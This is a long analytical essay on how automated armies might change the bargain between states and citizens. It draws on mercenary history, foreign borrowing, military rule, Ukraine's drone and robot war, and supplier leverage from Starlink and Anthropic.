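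This is close to what writers on automated armies fear. The wool workers could stop making cloth, but they didn't serve in the army, so they couldn't weaken it by deserting. Hawkwood can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rebels had already lost much of what they had won by the time the oligarchy returned.

Albrecht von Wallenstein worked on a much larger scale. In 1625 the Holy Roman Emperor, Ferdinand II, was fighting a war in Germany with very little money, and Wallenstein, a rich Bohemian nobleman, offered to raise an army on his own credit. He chose the officers and sold the army bread, boots and ammunition from his own estates. The districts where it camped had to pay "contributions", which were in effect taxes that soldiers collected. The army grew to more than 100,000 men. Ferdinand dismissed Wallenstein in 1630 under pressure from the German princes, recalled him when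 Sweden began to win, and later suspected him of negotiating with the enemy. In 1634 officers in the imperial service murdered Wallenstein with Ferdinand's approval.

Ferdinand avoided asking assemblies for much of the money, but he had to bargain with his general instead. The people who paid the contributions gained no rights, because taxpayers can withhold very little from an army that collects its own pay.

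Hesse-Cassel, a small German state, rented soldiers to other states. According to Tilly's 1990 book, it had 7 percent of its people under arms in the eighteenth century. About 12,000 soldiers stayed in garrisons at home, and the landgrave, its ruler, rented out another 12,000. The historian Peter Wilson places such deals within a wider "European fiscal-military system", in which soldiers and money regularly crossed borders. Landgrave Frederick II spent some of his earnings on poor relief and a maternity hospital. Most of these programs collapsed after the American war ended and other states turned to recruiting their own armies. Although his subjects had supplied the soldiers, much of the money came from a foreign government, so he had little reason to give taxpayers a say in how he spent it.

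The foreign government was Britain, which needed extra troops against the American rebels. Hiring Germans meant its ministers didn't have to persuade more Englishmen to enlist, but they still had to ask the House of Commons for the money, and the House debated the German contracts in 1776 before approving them.

### Lenders and taxpayers

A ruler who hired soldiers usually still had to deal with people who had money. Tilly told Vries and van den Hoven in *In gesprek met Charles Tilly* that rulers who wanted to buy the means of war needed the bourgeoisie, who organized the markets for soldiers, arms, supplies and transport.

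The Dutch Republic hired a large part of its army abroad. In the seventeenth century it could raise a loan of a million florins at 3 percent interest in two days, according to Tilly's 1990 book. A ruler who had to offer 12 percent would pay 120,000 florins a year in interest on that loan instead of 30,000. The Dutch could borrow cheaply partly because many of the lenders belonged to the same class of townsmen who sat in the provincial assemblies and voted on the taxes that would repay the loans. The Republic needed the assemblies to pay its foreign soldiers, so hiring them did not weaken the assemblies.

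The bargain left out many taxpayers. Dutch towns also taxed everyday goods such as beer, and most beer drinkers had no seat in any assembly.

*Paying for War and Building States*, a 2017 article on six European states between 1650 and 1800, helps to explain why lenders wanted strong tax offices. It finds that tax revenue per head grew where net creditors, people who had lent more than they owed, dominated the ruling coalition. These creditors would get their money back only if the government collected enough tax. In Poland-Lithuania, the nobles refused to pay more or to give the crown control over taxes. Six states are too few to settle much, but the pattern held after allowing for war and the growth of towns.

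### Why states stopped hiring soldiers

Tilly thought mercenaries went out of use because they were unreliable and could become rivals to the ruler who hired them, while a state's own citizens fought better and cost less. Machines would also be an outside source of fighting power, and states might give them up too if they have the same faults.

Mutiny was the most common problem. Spain's army in the Low Countries, which included soldiers from many countries, mutinied more than forty times between 1572 and 1607, usually because the crown had not paid it. In 1576 unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp and killed thousands of people. Autonomous weapons need no wages, so a government that used them would not face this kind of mutiny if it ran out of money, but it might still lose the technicians who kept the weapons working.

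A successful contractor could also take over the state. Francesco Sforza, a mercenary captain who had fought both for and against Milan, made himself its duke in 1450. This danger would remain with autonomous weapons and could well get worse, because Sforza needed thousands of armed men to follow him, while someone who controlled an automated army's command system might need only a few accomplices.

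Rulers also had to pay mercenaries enough to make them enlist, while conscripts had no choice and could be paid much less. Conscripts' low pay is largely why governments could afford armies of several hundred thousand men. Governments must also pay the market price for machines, but that price usually falls as factories make more of them, while the price of Swiss pikemen did not fall as rulers hired more.

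The supply of mercenaries also shrank as governments tried to stop their own people from fighting for others. The United States restricted enlistment for foreign powers in 1794, and Britain did the same in 1819. Governments can also restrict exports of weapons and components, so a state that buys its machines abroad might lose its supply when it needs them. A state that makes its own is much safer, and it can build a factory faster than it can raise a generation of soldiers.

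National armies did not always fight better than hired ones. Machiavelli, who despised mercenaries, organized a citizen militia for Florence, but it collapsed against Spanish professionals at Prato in 1512. The French armies of the 1790s were a more convincing example of the advantages of national armies because they were large, could replace their losses and often had some commitment to the cause. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, Prussia stopped recruiting foreigners and relied on its own population.

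Performance is probably the most important factor in comparing mercenaries with automated armies. States that fought one another dropped mercenaries when they found something better, and the same competition would push them to replace citizens with machines if machines fought better. So the end of the mercenary is poor evidence that states would give up automated armies. It may even be a warning, since it shows how quickly rivalry can make governments change who does their fighting.

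### War on foreign credit

Dutch lenders could influence their government because they lived under it. In the nineteenth century, many rulers could borrow from lenders abroad. Before the Napoleonic Wars, only a few European powers had access to international credit. Afterward, investors in London lent to dozens of governments, first in Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and later in Asia and North Africa.

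In *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, Queralt compares the effects of paying for wars with taxes and with foreign loans, using wars around the world from 1816 onward. Taxes made states better at assessing wealth and collecting what people owed. They also made it easier to adopt institutions that shared power with taxpayers, which helped preserve the gain. Foreign loans had no such lasting effect when a government stopped paying and then settled the debt with something other than tax revenue. Queralt concludes that global credit weakened the link between war, state making and political reform.

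In *Foreign Loans and State Weakening*, a summary of his 2022 book *Pawned States*, Queralt explains how this happened. Domestic creditors could jointly refuse a ruler new loans or back a rival for the throne, so rulers had good reason to build tax offices and repay their debts. Foreign creditors had less influence over who ruled, so they asked for collateral, such as a state-owned company. If the government defaulted, they took over the asset and ran it until they had recovered their money. Using more than 700 loans issued in London between 1858 and 1914, Queralt found that borrowers in the Global South paid a lower premium when they pledged public assets.

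In 1889, after a default and a disastrous war with Chile, Peru gave its foreign bondholders control of the state railways for 66 years in return for the cancellation of its debt.

A ruler might accept such terms because his successors would bear most of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he can pay for a war by building a tax office and giving taxpayers a say over spending, in which case he would lose 30 in power and money. Or he can borrow abroad, default, and hand over a customs house that brings in 8 a year. If the lenders keep it for fifteen years, the state loses 120. But if he expects to rule for only three more years, he personally loses 24, so he borrows, and taxpayers get no say over spending.

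According to Queralt, Japan kept foreign borrowing under control because it already had strong credit markets at home. Japan introduced conscription in 1873, but its first national election, in 1890, gave the vote only to men who paid at least 15 yen in direct national taxes, about 1 percent of the population. Most conscripts did not get the vote until 1925. Siam's kings also avoided heavy foreign borrowing, yet they ruled without a parliament until 1932. Raising money at home may give taxpayers a chance to demand a say in government, but they still have to be able to use it.

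Latin American countries fought many wars without building the strong states that bellicist theory predicts. *Blood and Debt* (Centeno 1997) studied 11 countries in the region, where for most of the nineteenth century at least a third of governments were fighting their neighbors, their own citizens or a colonial power. Argentina spent at least 93 percent of its budget on the military and its debts in every year from 1840 to 1850. But neither Brazil nor Chile, the countries with the best figures, ever raised half as much revenue per head as Britain.

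Brazil and Chile also relied more on customs duties, which made up at least two-thirds of their revenue, compared with about a third in Britain. A government can collect customs from a few merchants at a port, without sending officials into every village or explaining itself to the people who live there.

Foreign money is only part of Centeno's explanation. He argues that war builds a state only if the government cannot get funds more easily elsewhere, already has an administration that can handle them, and has authority over its territory with the support of powerful local groups. Many Latin American governments met none of these conditions. Colombia's army had 511 men in 1858, a year before another civil war broke out. Without credit, such a government might have lost the war instead of bargaining with taxpayers.

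Centeno avoided formal statistics because the figures were too poor, and he measured taxes rather than rights. His evidence is therefore better at showing that war need not create a tax state than at showing what citizens would have won from one. Queralt has broader evidence and connects it directly to power sharing, but governments that chose foreign loans were often already unstable, so the loans' effect is hard to isolate.

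### Armies with a foreign patron

Tilly argued at the end of the 1985 essay that many newer states, unlike the older European ones, had acquired their armies from abroad "without the same internal forging of mutual constraints between rulers and ruled". A great power supplied weapons and training in exchange for commodities or an alliance. If it also guaranteed the country's borders, the army had little to do abroad and was more powerful than any other organization in the country. Tilly expected its officers to be strongly tempted to take over the government.

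Tilly developed this argument in the last chapter of the 1990 book and restated it in *War and State Power* (1991), an article for MERIP's magazine about the Middle East. He wrote that in recent decades the military had ruled openly or held great independent power in roughly 40 percent of the world's states. Coups had become the most common way of changing rulers outside the West in the 1960s and 1970s. He blamed the Cold War for much of this, because the United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies by arming them.

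*Dependent state formation and Third World militarization* (1993) adds a reason why rulers welcomed the weapons. According to the article, Western states had mostly faced threats from other states, while many governments in poorer countries were fairly safe from their neighbors but not from their own people. Elites who lacked support at home could get help abroad against their domestic opponents. These states therefore fail to meet two of the five conditions, rivalry and the lack of an outside source, and it is hard to say which failure mattered more.

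The Middle East allows a better test because its states did fight each other. By 1986 one Iraqi in 20 was serving in the armed forces, as were more than one in 30 people in Israel and Syria. Iraq spent almost a third of its national income on the military. Its conscripts won no say in government, although Tilly's theory implies that a mass army and a dangerous rival in Iran should have given them a lot to bargain with. Saddam Hussein could buy weapons abroad with oil revenue and loans from other Arab states, and his security services made it extremely dangerous to refuse to serve.

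Israel also received American weapons and a great deal of American money, yet it kept holding competitive elections, though not for the Palestinians in the territories it occupied. It had strong civilian parties and institutions before it received much foreign aid, and it taxed its citizens heavily. Foreign arms evidently do not destroy an existing bargain between a government and organized citizens, at least while the government still needs their taxes.

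Alliances can have a similar effect on taxes. The conference paper *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) finds that autocracies with strong allies responded to military pressure by taking as much wealth as they could in the short term, but built no lasting fiscal institutions. Where taxes rose permanently, a new agreement between the state and its taxpayers had made the increase possible.

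### Soldiers in government after 1990

Tilly expected great powers to compete less for allies and arms markets after the Cold War. If his explanation was right, armies should then have become less dominant, and on the whole they did. Geddes (2014) reports in *Military Rule* that military rule had become less common over two decades, though the military still governed 19 percent of countries in the first decade of this century. Tilly's figure of 40 percent is not directly comparable because it included civilian governments with very powerful armies. In Latin America, soldiers governed 13 of 20 states in 1954, but military rule has almost disappeared there since the 1990s.

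The timing fits Tilly's thesis, but it also fits other explanations. *Since 1945*, an encyclopedia article on military rule in Latin America, attributes such rule largely to weak civilian institutions and elected governments that failed to win popular support. Countries could have improved both without any change in the arms trade. South Korea and Taiwan, which the United States had armed for decades, began to democratize in 1987, before the Cold War ended. By then both paid for their armies mainly from their own taxes, and huge street protests had forced South Korea's government to give in.

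Egypt looks much more like Tilly's prediction. Its army has received about $1.3 billion a year from the United States since the 1980s, and in 2013 it overthrew the country's first freely elected president. The Middle East Institute's *Arab Armed Forces* notes that specialists on Arab militaries had been more hopeful than historical sociologists such as Tilly that those militaries could build states. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers also seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. Several of these armies had received Western training, but a patron can strengthen an army without gaining much control over it, and the new rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger later expelled French troops.

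Foreign military help has sometimes made civil rights safer. In the late nineteenth century, South American governments hired European officers to train their armies, as Chile did with the Prussian Emil Körner in 1885. *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America* links more professional armies to fewer revolts. Governments had often responded to revolts by suspending civil rights, censoring newspapers and arresting opposition candidates, so fewer revolts gave them fewer occasions to do so. But professional officers were also better able to take power themselves, as Chile's did in 1924 and 1973.

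Patrons can also ask for concessions. In November 1991 foreign donors suspended new aid to Kenya, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi legalized opposition parties. Kenyans had demanded this for some time, but the donors could withhold money. Rights that depend on a patron's demands are at risk when the patron loses interest or has other priorities.

### Who fought and who paid

The source of the money seems to explain these outcomes better than the source of the soldiers:

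| State | Who fought | Who paid | Result for people at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic, 17th century | Many foreigners | Domestic taxpayers and lenders | Assemblies kept control of spending |
| Hesse-Cassel, 18th century | Mostly subjects | Foreign governments, in large part | Services that mostly did not last |
| Japan, 1890 | Conscripts | Mainly domestic taxpayers | A vote for the richest taxpayers |
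| Iraq, 1980s | Conscripts | Buyers of oil and foreign lenders | No say in government |

Four cases are too few to prove the point, and Prussia and Siam raised money at home without giving most people a say. Still, subjects who served in large numbers gained little in Hesse-Cassel and Iraq, while Dutch burghers who hired others to fight kept their political power.

An automated army that a government buys with domestic taxes or loans would resemble the Dutch arrangement. Conscripts would lose their leverage, and the government would bargain instead with taxpayers, lenders and perhaps the technology firms that supply the machines. Most people might fare rather badly, as they did in the Dutch Republic, but the government would still have to answer to some domestic groups.

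If the money also comes from outside, through foreign aid or oil exports, the ruler no longer has to bargain with most people at home over war. The ruler still has to satisfy a lender, a patron or a customer, and that dependence can be severe. The Afghan army collapsed in 2021 as the United States, which had paid for most of it, withdrew. American voters had the power to cut off that money, while Afghan taxpayers did not.

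Wallenstein's army is the worst precedent for taxpayers, because the people who lived where it camped paid for it and still had no say. The comparison with the Dutch holds only if taxpayers can refuse to pay.

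## What automated armies still need from people

No state has an automated army yet, but Ukraine and Russia have come closest. By late 2026 both were using enormous numbers of drones and ground robots, and both were still short of soldiers. Their war shows which people an army of machines still needs. Those people have bargaining power only if they meet the second of the five conditions, withholding, which means being able to refuse the army something it needs, preferably as a group.

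### From Lyptsi to Lyman

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending any soldiers onto the battlefield. According to Severini, the brigade used ground vehicles with machine-gun turrets, drones that carried grenades and rifles, and drones that exploded on impact. The machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. The attack kept soldiers out of danger, but it did not show that an army could do without them, because soldiers steered the machines by remote control.

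In August 2024, Ukrainian commandos raided the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea. In July 2026, an unmanned boat landed a robot there instead, armed with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting, as Bidochko (2026) describes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. By September, heavy drones were dropping attack robots more than 10 kilometers behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*.

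The largest attempt came in November, when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots toward Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, with no infantry. Russian drones stopped them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the failure won't matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. The Ukrainian channel 24 Канал (2026), in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, called it the first assault in history by robots alone, though Khartiia seems to have carried one out earlier. People also controlled the robots remotely in the Lyman attack.

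Bidochko reports that in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of ground robot tasks involve carrying supplies or evacuating people, and 2 percent are combat. Drones have made the last few kilometers before the front too dangerous for trucks, so soldiers often had to carry water, ammunition and batteries forward on foot. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him before a seventh brought him back alive.

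Robots across the Ukrainian military made 7,511 supply and evacuation trips in January 2026 and 31,769 in November, according to defense ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The November total averages about one trip every 80 seconds.

In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Molloy attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties to small aerial drones. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. In 2025, more than 500 companies made 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots fly through video goggles. In *Teaching Humans in the Loop*, Matlack and Gill (2026) expect Ukraine to make seven million drones of all kinds in 2026.

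Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, so manufacturers have added software that guides some drones over the last stretch to the target. Severini writes that both sides have also used fully autonomous drones, and that these have killed soldiers. He adds that full autonomy has only begun to affect strategy.

### Soldiers are still scarce

Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (2026) reports that many Ukrainian frontline units had 50 to 60 percent of their intended troops, and some only 30 percent. In places, at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometers of front. Machines make such thin lines possible, but the shortage still limits what Ukraine can do. In October, ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026) quoted a deputy battalion commander near Pokrovsk saying he had barely enough people to hold his sector. Ukraine also lacked the troops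 to fully exploit openings its drones had created.

Ukrainians are withholding military service on a large scale. In March the defense minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 2 million men were evading service and 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. The military has about a million people. The government has responded partly with force. Recruiters stop men on streets and trains, and deserters face up to 12 years in prison. In June Fedorov also introduced contracts that offered infantry higher pay and fixed terms of service.

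A fixed term of service is a concession in Tilly's sense because it limits how long the state can keep a soldier. It is a much smaller concession than the vote, and the men won it by hiding separately rather than organizing. Their refusal to serve also gives the government another reason to buy robots. Refusing can therefore win better terms now but leave fewer people able to ask for them later.

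Russia has more men but seems to have similar trouble. In *Russia now sends mobilized men to front in 5 to 7 days* (Mukhina, 2026), a Ukrainian drone commander said that Russian losses exceeded recruitment and that Russia was also paying foreigners to fight. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026) reports that Russia's drone forces grew from 86,000 people in January to 114,000 on May 1. Their reported target for the end of the year is 168,000, more than twice the size of the British Army.

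Yet ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026) reported in June that Russia had recruited only 14,500 people into these units under contract that year, about a fifth of its plan. If both figures are right, roughly half of the growth must have come from elsewhere, probably transfers from other units. Both figures come from Ukrainian commanders describing their enemy, so they could easily be wrong.

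Armies also fall back on people when they run out of machines. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, relays a Ukrainian claim that the robot losses forced Russia to use troops and armored vehicles for supply runs again. The Ukrainian General Staff's count is only 3,213 since 2022, so the scale is uncertain. But a government that can lose robots faster than it replaces them has good reason to keep a list of people it can call up.

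Several European governments have come to a similar view. In January 2024 Latvia brought back conscription, which it had ended in the 2000s. Denmark extended its draft lottery to women turning 18 from July 2025 onward and decided to lengthen service from four months to eleven. In October 2025 Croatia's parliament voted to restore two months of compulsory training, which the country had suspended in 2008. In December 2025 Germany's parliament required 18-year-old men to complete a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, but kept service voluntary unless parliament votes otherwise. Lithuania and Sweden had already restored conscription in the 2010s, after Russia took Crimea.

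These governments all cited the threat from Russia. They wanted larger reserves than volunteers could fill, and many also doubted that the United States would defend Europe as reliably as before. They chose to call up or register more people even while watching the most automated war in history and buying drones themselves. But most of these drafts take only part of each age group, and Croatia's training is very short, so none has yet brought back the mass armies of the last century. Germany is also trying to attract volunteers with pay of about 2,600 euros a month. Like Ukraine's infantry, its recruits are getting money rather than new political rights, since they can already vote.

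### Technicians behind the machines

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, thinks that people who expect machines to replace soldiers overlook the new work that machines create. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he distinguishes substitutes, which take over a job, from complements, which become more valuable when something else gets cheaper. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter and jam. Cars were substitutes for horses, but they needed complements such as roads, garages and filling stations. He expects military AI to create a similar demand for people who maintain, correct and coordinate it.

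Lindsay takes his main example from the 1980s, when the United States planned a largely automatic defense against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because nobody could test its software under realistic conditions. Parnas observed that military software became reliable only when people repaired it while it was in use. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks.

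Ukraine's drones need much the same attention. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, most Ukrainian developers send technicians to the front to gather information and make upgrades. Molloy describes how control frequencies, circuit boards and software changed within a year as each side learned to jam the other. Ukraine's armed forces had no formal drone specialty when the war began, but have since created separate specialties for operating and supporting particular types of drone.

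This evidence supports Lindsay on complements, but it fits less well with his broader doubts about military automation. He joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, and three years later drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine. AI can also now do a good deal of programming and fault-finding, so machines may take over some of the complementary work.

The people who do this work may also be too few to replace conscripts as a political force. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, make up 2.5 percent of the military's personnel and get credit for 35 percent of the targets it hits, according to Радіо Свобода's *Сили безпілотних систем*. In a military of about a million, that would be roughly 25,000 people, though many more drone crews serve in ordinary brigades. Drone crews are much harder to replace than riflemen, but as soldiers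 they would face prison if they refused to fly.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that when two states with similar technology fight for survival, each answers the other's escalation until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. It also recalls poor predictions, including one by a British intelligence analyst in 2017 that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025. The US military still had well over a million people on active duty that year.

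Ukraine fits part of this argument. Its survival is at stake, neither side has a lasting technological advantage, and both still need more people than they can easily find. But 12 fighters on several kilometers of front is far fewer than armies used to need. The argument may not hold against a much weaker enemy, or in a war where factories could replace machines faster than governments could train soldiers. The argument is a good reason to keep an army that can grow, but a weaker reason to expect every major war to need millions of men.

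### What machines do to the politics of war

If soldiers no longer die, a government has less need to persuade anyone before it fights. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) treats an army as a kind of factory that combines labor, equipment and other inputs to produce security. Armies have long replaced people with tanks and aircraft, but someone still had to be near the fighting to make judgments. Remote control lets that person make them from a distance.

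Gartzke expects automation to lead governments to use force more often, because they will lose fewer of their own people and can start a conflict with little debate at home. He points to American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen. In Tilly's Europe, the cost of a campaign often forced a king to summon an assembly. A government that already owned its machines might fight a small war without asking for anything new.

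He also expects these wars to be less decisive. In his account, fighting helps to end a dispute because each side learns how strong the other is and how much it is prepared to suffer. A government that risks only robots might be strong, but its enemy learns little about how much it would sacrifice. The enemy then has less reason to give in, and the war could drag on. An enemy that cannot find soldiers to hurt will also be more tempted to attack civilians.

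If he is right, rivalry could continue or even get worse while governments had less reason to bargain over soldiers. But longer wars would cost more in total, and governments would again have to turn to taxpayers for the money. Attacks on civilians would also make a government depend on ordinary people to keep working, repair the damage and stay in the country. People can withhold some of this by leaving, as millions of Ukrainians have, but those who leave separately are poorly placed to demand a say in government.

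Gartzke's argument is theoretical, and Ukraine is a poor test of it because casualties there remain high despite the use of machines. The front is deadly partly because both sides have drones. Drone pilots are also targets. The Kyiv Independent describes an elite Russian unit, Rubicon, that hunts Ukrainian operators. A war in which only one side has capable robots, such as an American campaign against insurgents, fits his argument much better.

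### Three degrees of automation

How much people can withhold depends on how far automation goes. The table lists who could withhold each resource in three cases: an army in which machines assist soldiers, an automated army in an ordinary economy, and an automated army in an economy where machines do nearly all the work.

| Resource | Machines assist soldiers | Machines fight, and people build, maintain and pay | Machines do nearly all the work of the economy too |
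|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscripts and volunteers | A small number of operators and guards | Almost nobody |
| Labor | Workers in arms factories, transport and repair | Many of the same workers | Almost nobody |
| Skill | Pilots, technicians and programmers | Engineers, technicians and programmers | Perhaps a few specialists |
| Money | Taxpayers, lenders and foreign donors | Taxpayers, lenders and foreign donors | Mainly the owners of the machines |
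| Chips | Chip makers and the governments that license exports | The same, with more at stake | The same, unless the state has its own chip factories |
| Software | Software and network companies | The same, with more at stake | Whoever controls the AI systems |

Ukraine in 2026 is a case of **machines assisting soldiers**. Infantry can still hide, desert or hold out for better terms. The army also needs things from many other people, but some of them live abroad. Ukraine has been replacing Chinese drones and parts with its own because a foreign supplier could cut off deliveries, and Molloy notes that Ukraine's plans to double production depended on foreign funding. A Chinese manufacturer or a European finance minister could weaken Ukraine's army by withholding parts or money, but neither needs to use that power to seek rights for Ukrainians.

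If machines do the fighting and people build, maintain and pay for them, conscripts lose most of their leverage. Workers may gain some, since a strike at a drone factory could have the effect a mutiny once had. A government with 500 manufacturers can survive a strike at one, so workers would have to organize across companies. A country that bought from two or three large factories would be more vulnerable.

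Taxpayers keep their leverage because a state still needs money to buy autonomous weapons, even if it no longer needs people to fire them. *Ghost in the Machine* uses American figures to show that a smaller force can cost more. In 2008 the base defense budget, which excluded the cost of current wars, was about $480 billion for 1.5 million active-duty members. In 2024 the government requested $895 billion for 1.28 million. Spending per member rose from about $320,000 to $700,000, an increase of roughly half after inflation.

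Most of that increase had nothing to do with robots, and cheap drones might reverse the trend. But a robot force would have to become extremely cheap before a government could pay for it without taxing its people, unless the government had oil or a generous ally. Soldiers pay taxes too, so a man who loses his leverage as a conscript may keep some as a taxpayer. A poor man who pays little tax would lose more than a rich one.

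If machines also do nearly all the work in the economy, wages no longer provide much tax revenue, and most people have neither labor nor money to withhold. The owners of the machines would have both, but their position could be weaker than that of the merchants who bargained with European kings, because they could not move data centers or automated factories out of reach as merchants could move coin. Owners could still refuse software updates or lock the government out of a system. However, a government that controlled its own weapons and could run them without outside help would have little reason to bargain even with the owners.

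### Starlink

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has carried much of Ukraine's military communication since 2022. Drone teams use it to share video, and operators can steer robots through it where jamming blocks ordinary radio and satellite navigation. Because Ukraine relied on Starlink, a businessman abroad could limit where it fought. In 2022 Musk refused to provide coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

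Russian forces also used Starlink terminals, without an agreement with SpaceX. The Kyiv Independent reported that Fedorov persuaded Musk to have them disabled in February 2026, and that this did lasting damage to Russian command and to drones and ground vehicles that had relied on the service. Russia is working on its own satellite network, though Ukraine's drone commander expects it to be much worse.

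Severini adds that during the recent war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over which subscription the military needed for its unmanned weapons, and the cost of each drone doubled.

Musk's leverage came from having no close competitor. Unlike a conscript, he did not need thousands of others to refuse with him, and he could act within hours. So far as these cases show, the supplier got a higher price and some influence over how armies fought, but ordinary Ukrainians gained nothing they could later enforce against their government. A supplier's bargain with a state can easily leave everyone else out, much as Dutch lenders' bargains left out most beer drinkers.

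### Anthropic and the Department of War

The AI company Anthropic asked for something closer to a right when it supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded permission for every lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep military contractors from using its products in their work for the department, and Anthropic went to court.

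The US military nevertheless used Claude during its strikes on Iran, which Severini takes as a sign of how indispensable private AI companies have become. That seems right for the short term, since software is hard to remove from a planning system in the middle of a war. Barrett-Taylor and Ford describe the same dependence more generally in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"*. Armed forces used to own the equipment they bought, but now they increasingly rent cloud computing and software, which work only while the provider is willing and able to keep them running.

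But the episode also shows the limits of a supplier's leverage. The department kept using the models despite the dispute, and it could turn to Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. Similarly, Google's employees withheld their skills from the Pentagon in 2018 but did not stop it from getting them elsewhere. They protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google left it. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over much of the work, and the program grew from a $70 million contract to $1.5 billion, by Severini's figures.

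The limit on surveillance that Anthropic demanded would protect many people besides the company. Some of the demands that English barons and townsmen made of their kings also later benefited others. The difference is that citizens cannot make a company insist on such a limit, and Anthropic could drop the demand next year for a better contract. Citizens would be more secure if Congress wrote the limit into law, but they would need political power of their own to bring that about.

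### Whether the state could take over the companies

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can try to seize the supplier. Severini calls this option "illusory" because he expects the staff to leave. He also argues that control gets harder to recover over time, since the knowledge needed to inspect and repair a complex system stays inside the company that runs it.

Governments have many powers short of ownership. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, an American president can require companies to accept military orders and fill them before others. It is much less clear whether the act would allow the government to make an AI company retrain a model or remove its safeguards. Governments can also ban exports, keep inventions secret and exclude a company from public contracts, as the Department of War tried to do with Anthropic. Exclusion punishes a company but does not give the government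 a working model, so it is most useful as a threat or when a competitor can supply the same thing.

Courts can restrain these powers. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. Congress could have given him that authority, though, and companies in less law-abiding countries could not rely on a court.

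Seizure has also worked better than Severini's argument suggests. The United States ran its railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 with most of the same managers and workers. France nationalized much of its aircraft industry in 1936 and 1937. Production fell at first, then rose steeply in 1939 as war approached. These cases suggest that many employees stay when they believe in the war or have few other places to work. They don't refute Severini, because railways and aircraft changed more slowly than AI models do.

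A government could also stop employees from emigrating. Suppliers have leverage, but much of it depends on laws and courts that the government has not yet overridden.

Workers can face the same pressure as owners. In June 1941 about 2,500 American troops took over a North American Aviation plant in California, where a strike had stopped the production of military aircraft. The government also threatened to cancel strikers' draft exemptions. The strike collapsed, but the workers soon won most of the pay rise they had asked for. A government with an automated army could still send guards to a factory, but it could no longer credibly threaten to draft the workers into the infantry.

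## Automated force against a state's own citizens

A state that needs people's taxes or labor has little reason to bargain for them if it can easily take them by force. The fourth of the five conditions is therefore that coercing people is harder than making concessions to them. Much of that difficulty has come from relying on soldiers and police, whom a ruler has to feed and pay, and who may not obey.

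### Disarmed civilians

European rulers made force cheaper long before anyone built a robot, by disarming their subjects. Tilly's 1990 book describes this as a series of small steps. Governments collected weapons after rebellions, banned duels and private armies, licensed guns and controlled the workshops that made them. Eventually it seemed normal for armed agents of the state to face unarmed civilians. (Tilly noted that the United States, where civilians kept their guns, was an exception among Western countries.)

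He concluded that no faction could any longer seize a Western state without active help from some part of its armed forces. The popular resistance that Tilly credited with winning concessions came to face a similar limit. Once the government had nearly all the weapons, open resistance usually succeeded only if the men carrying them hesitated to use them.

On March 11, 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd. They mutinied the next morning, other regiments joined them, and the tsar abdicated three days later.

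### When armies refuse to fire

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, examined 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded an autocrat's departure and the police could not contain it. The ruler's survival then depended on the army. Their list of cases gives these outcomes:

| What the army did | Crises | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
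|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Withheld support from the ruler | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Seized power itself | 6 | 6 | 1 (no figure for one case) |

Soldiers were an unreliable safeguard, since they attacked the protesters in almost half of the crises. Yet 12 of the 19 rulers whose armies attacked still fell, most often because their own allies turned on them. The biggest difference was that democracy followed more often when soldiers refused to attack. Their refusal may not be the only reason, because generals are more likely to abandon a ruler who already seems likely to fall.

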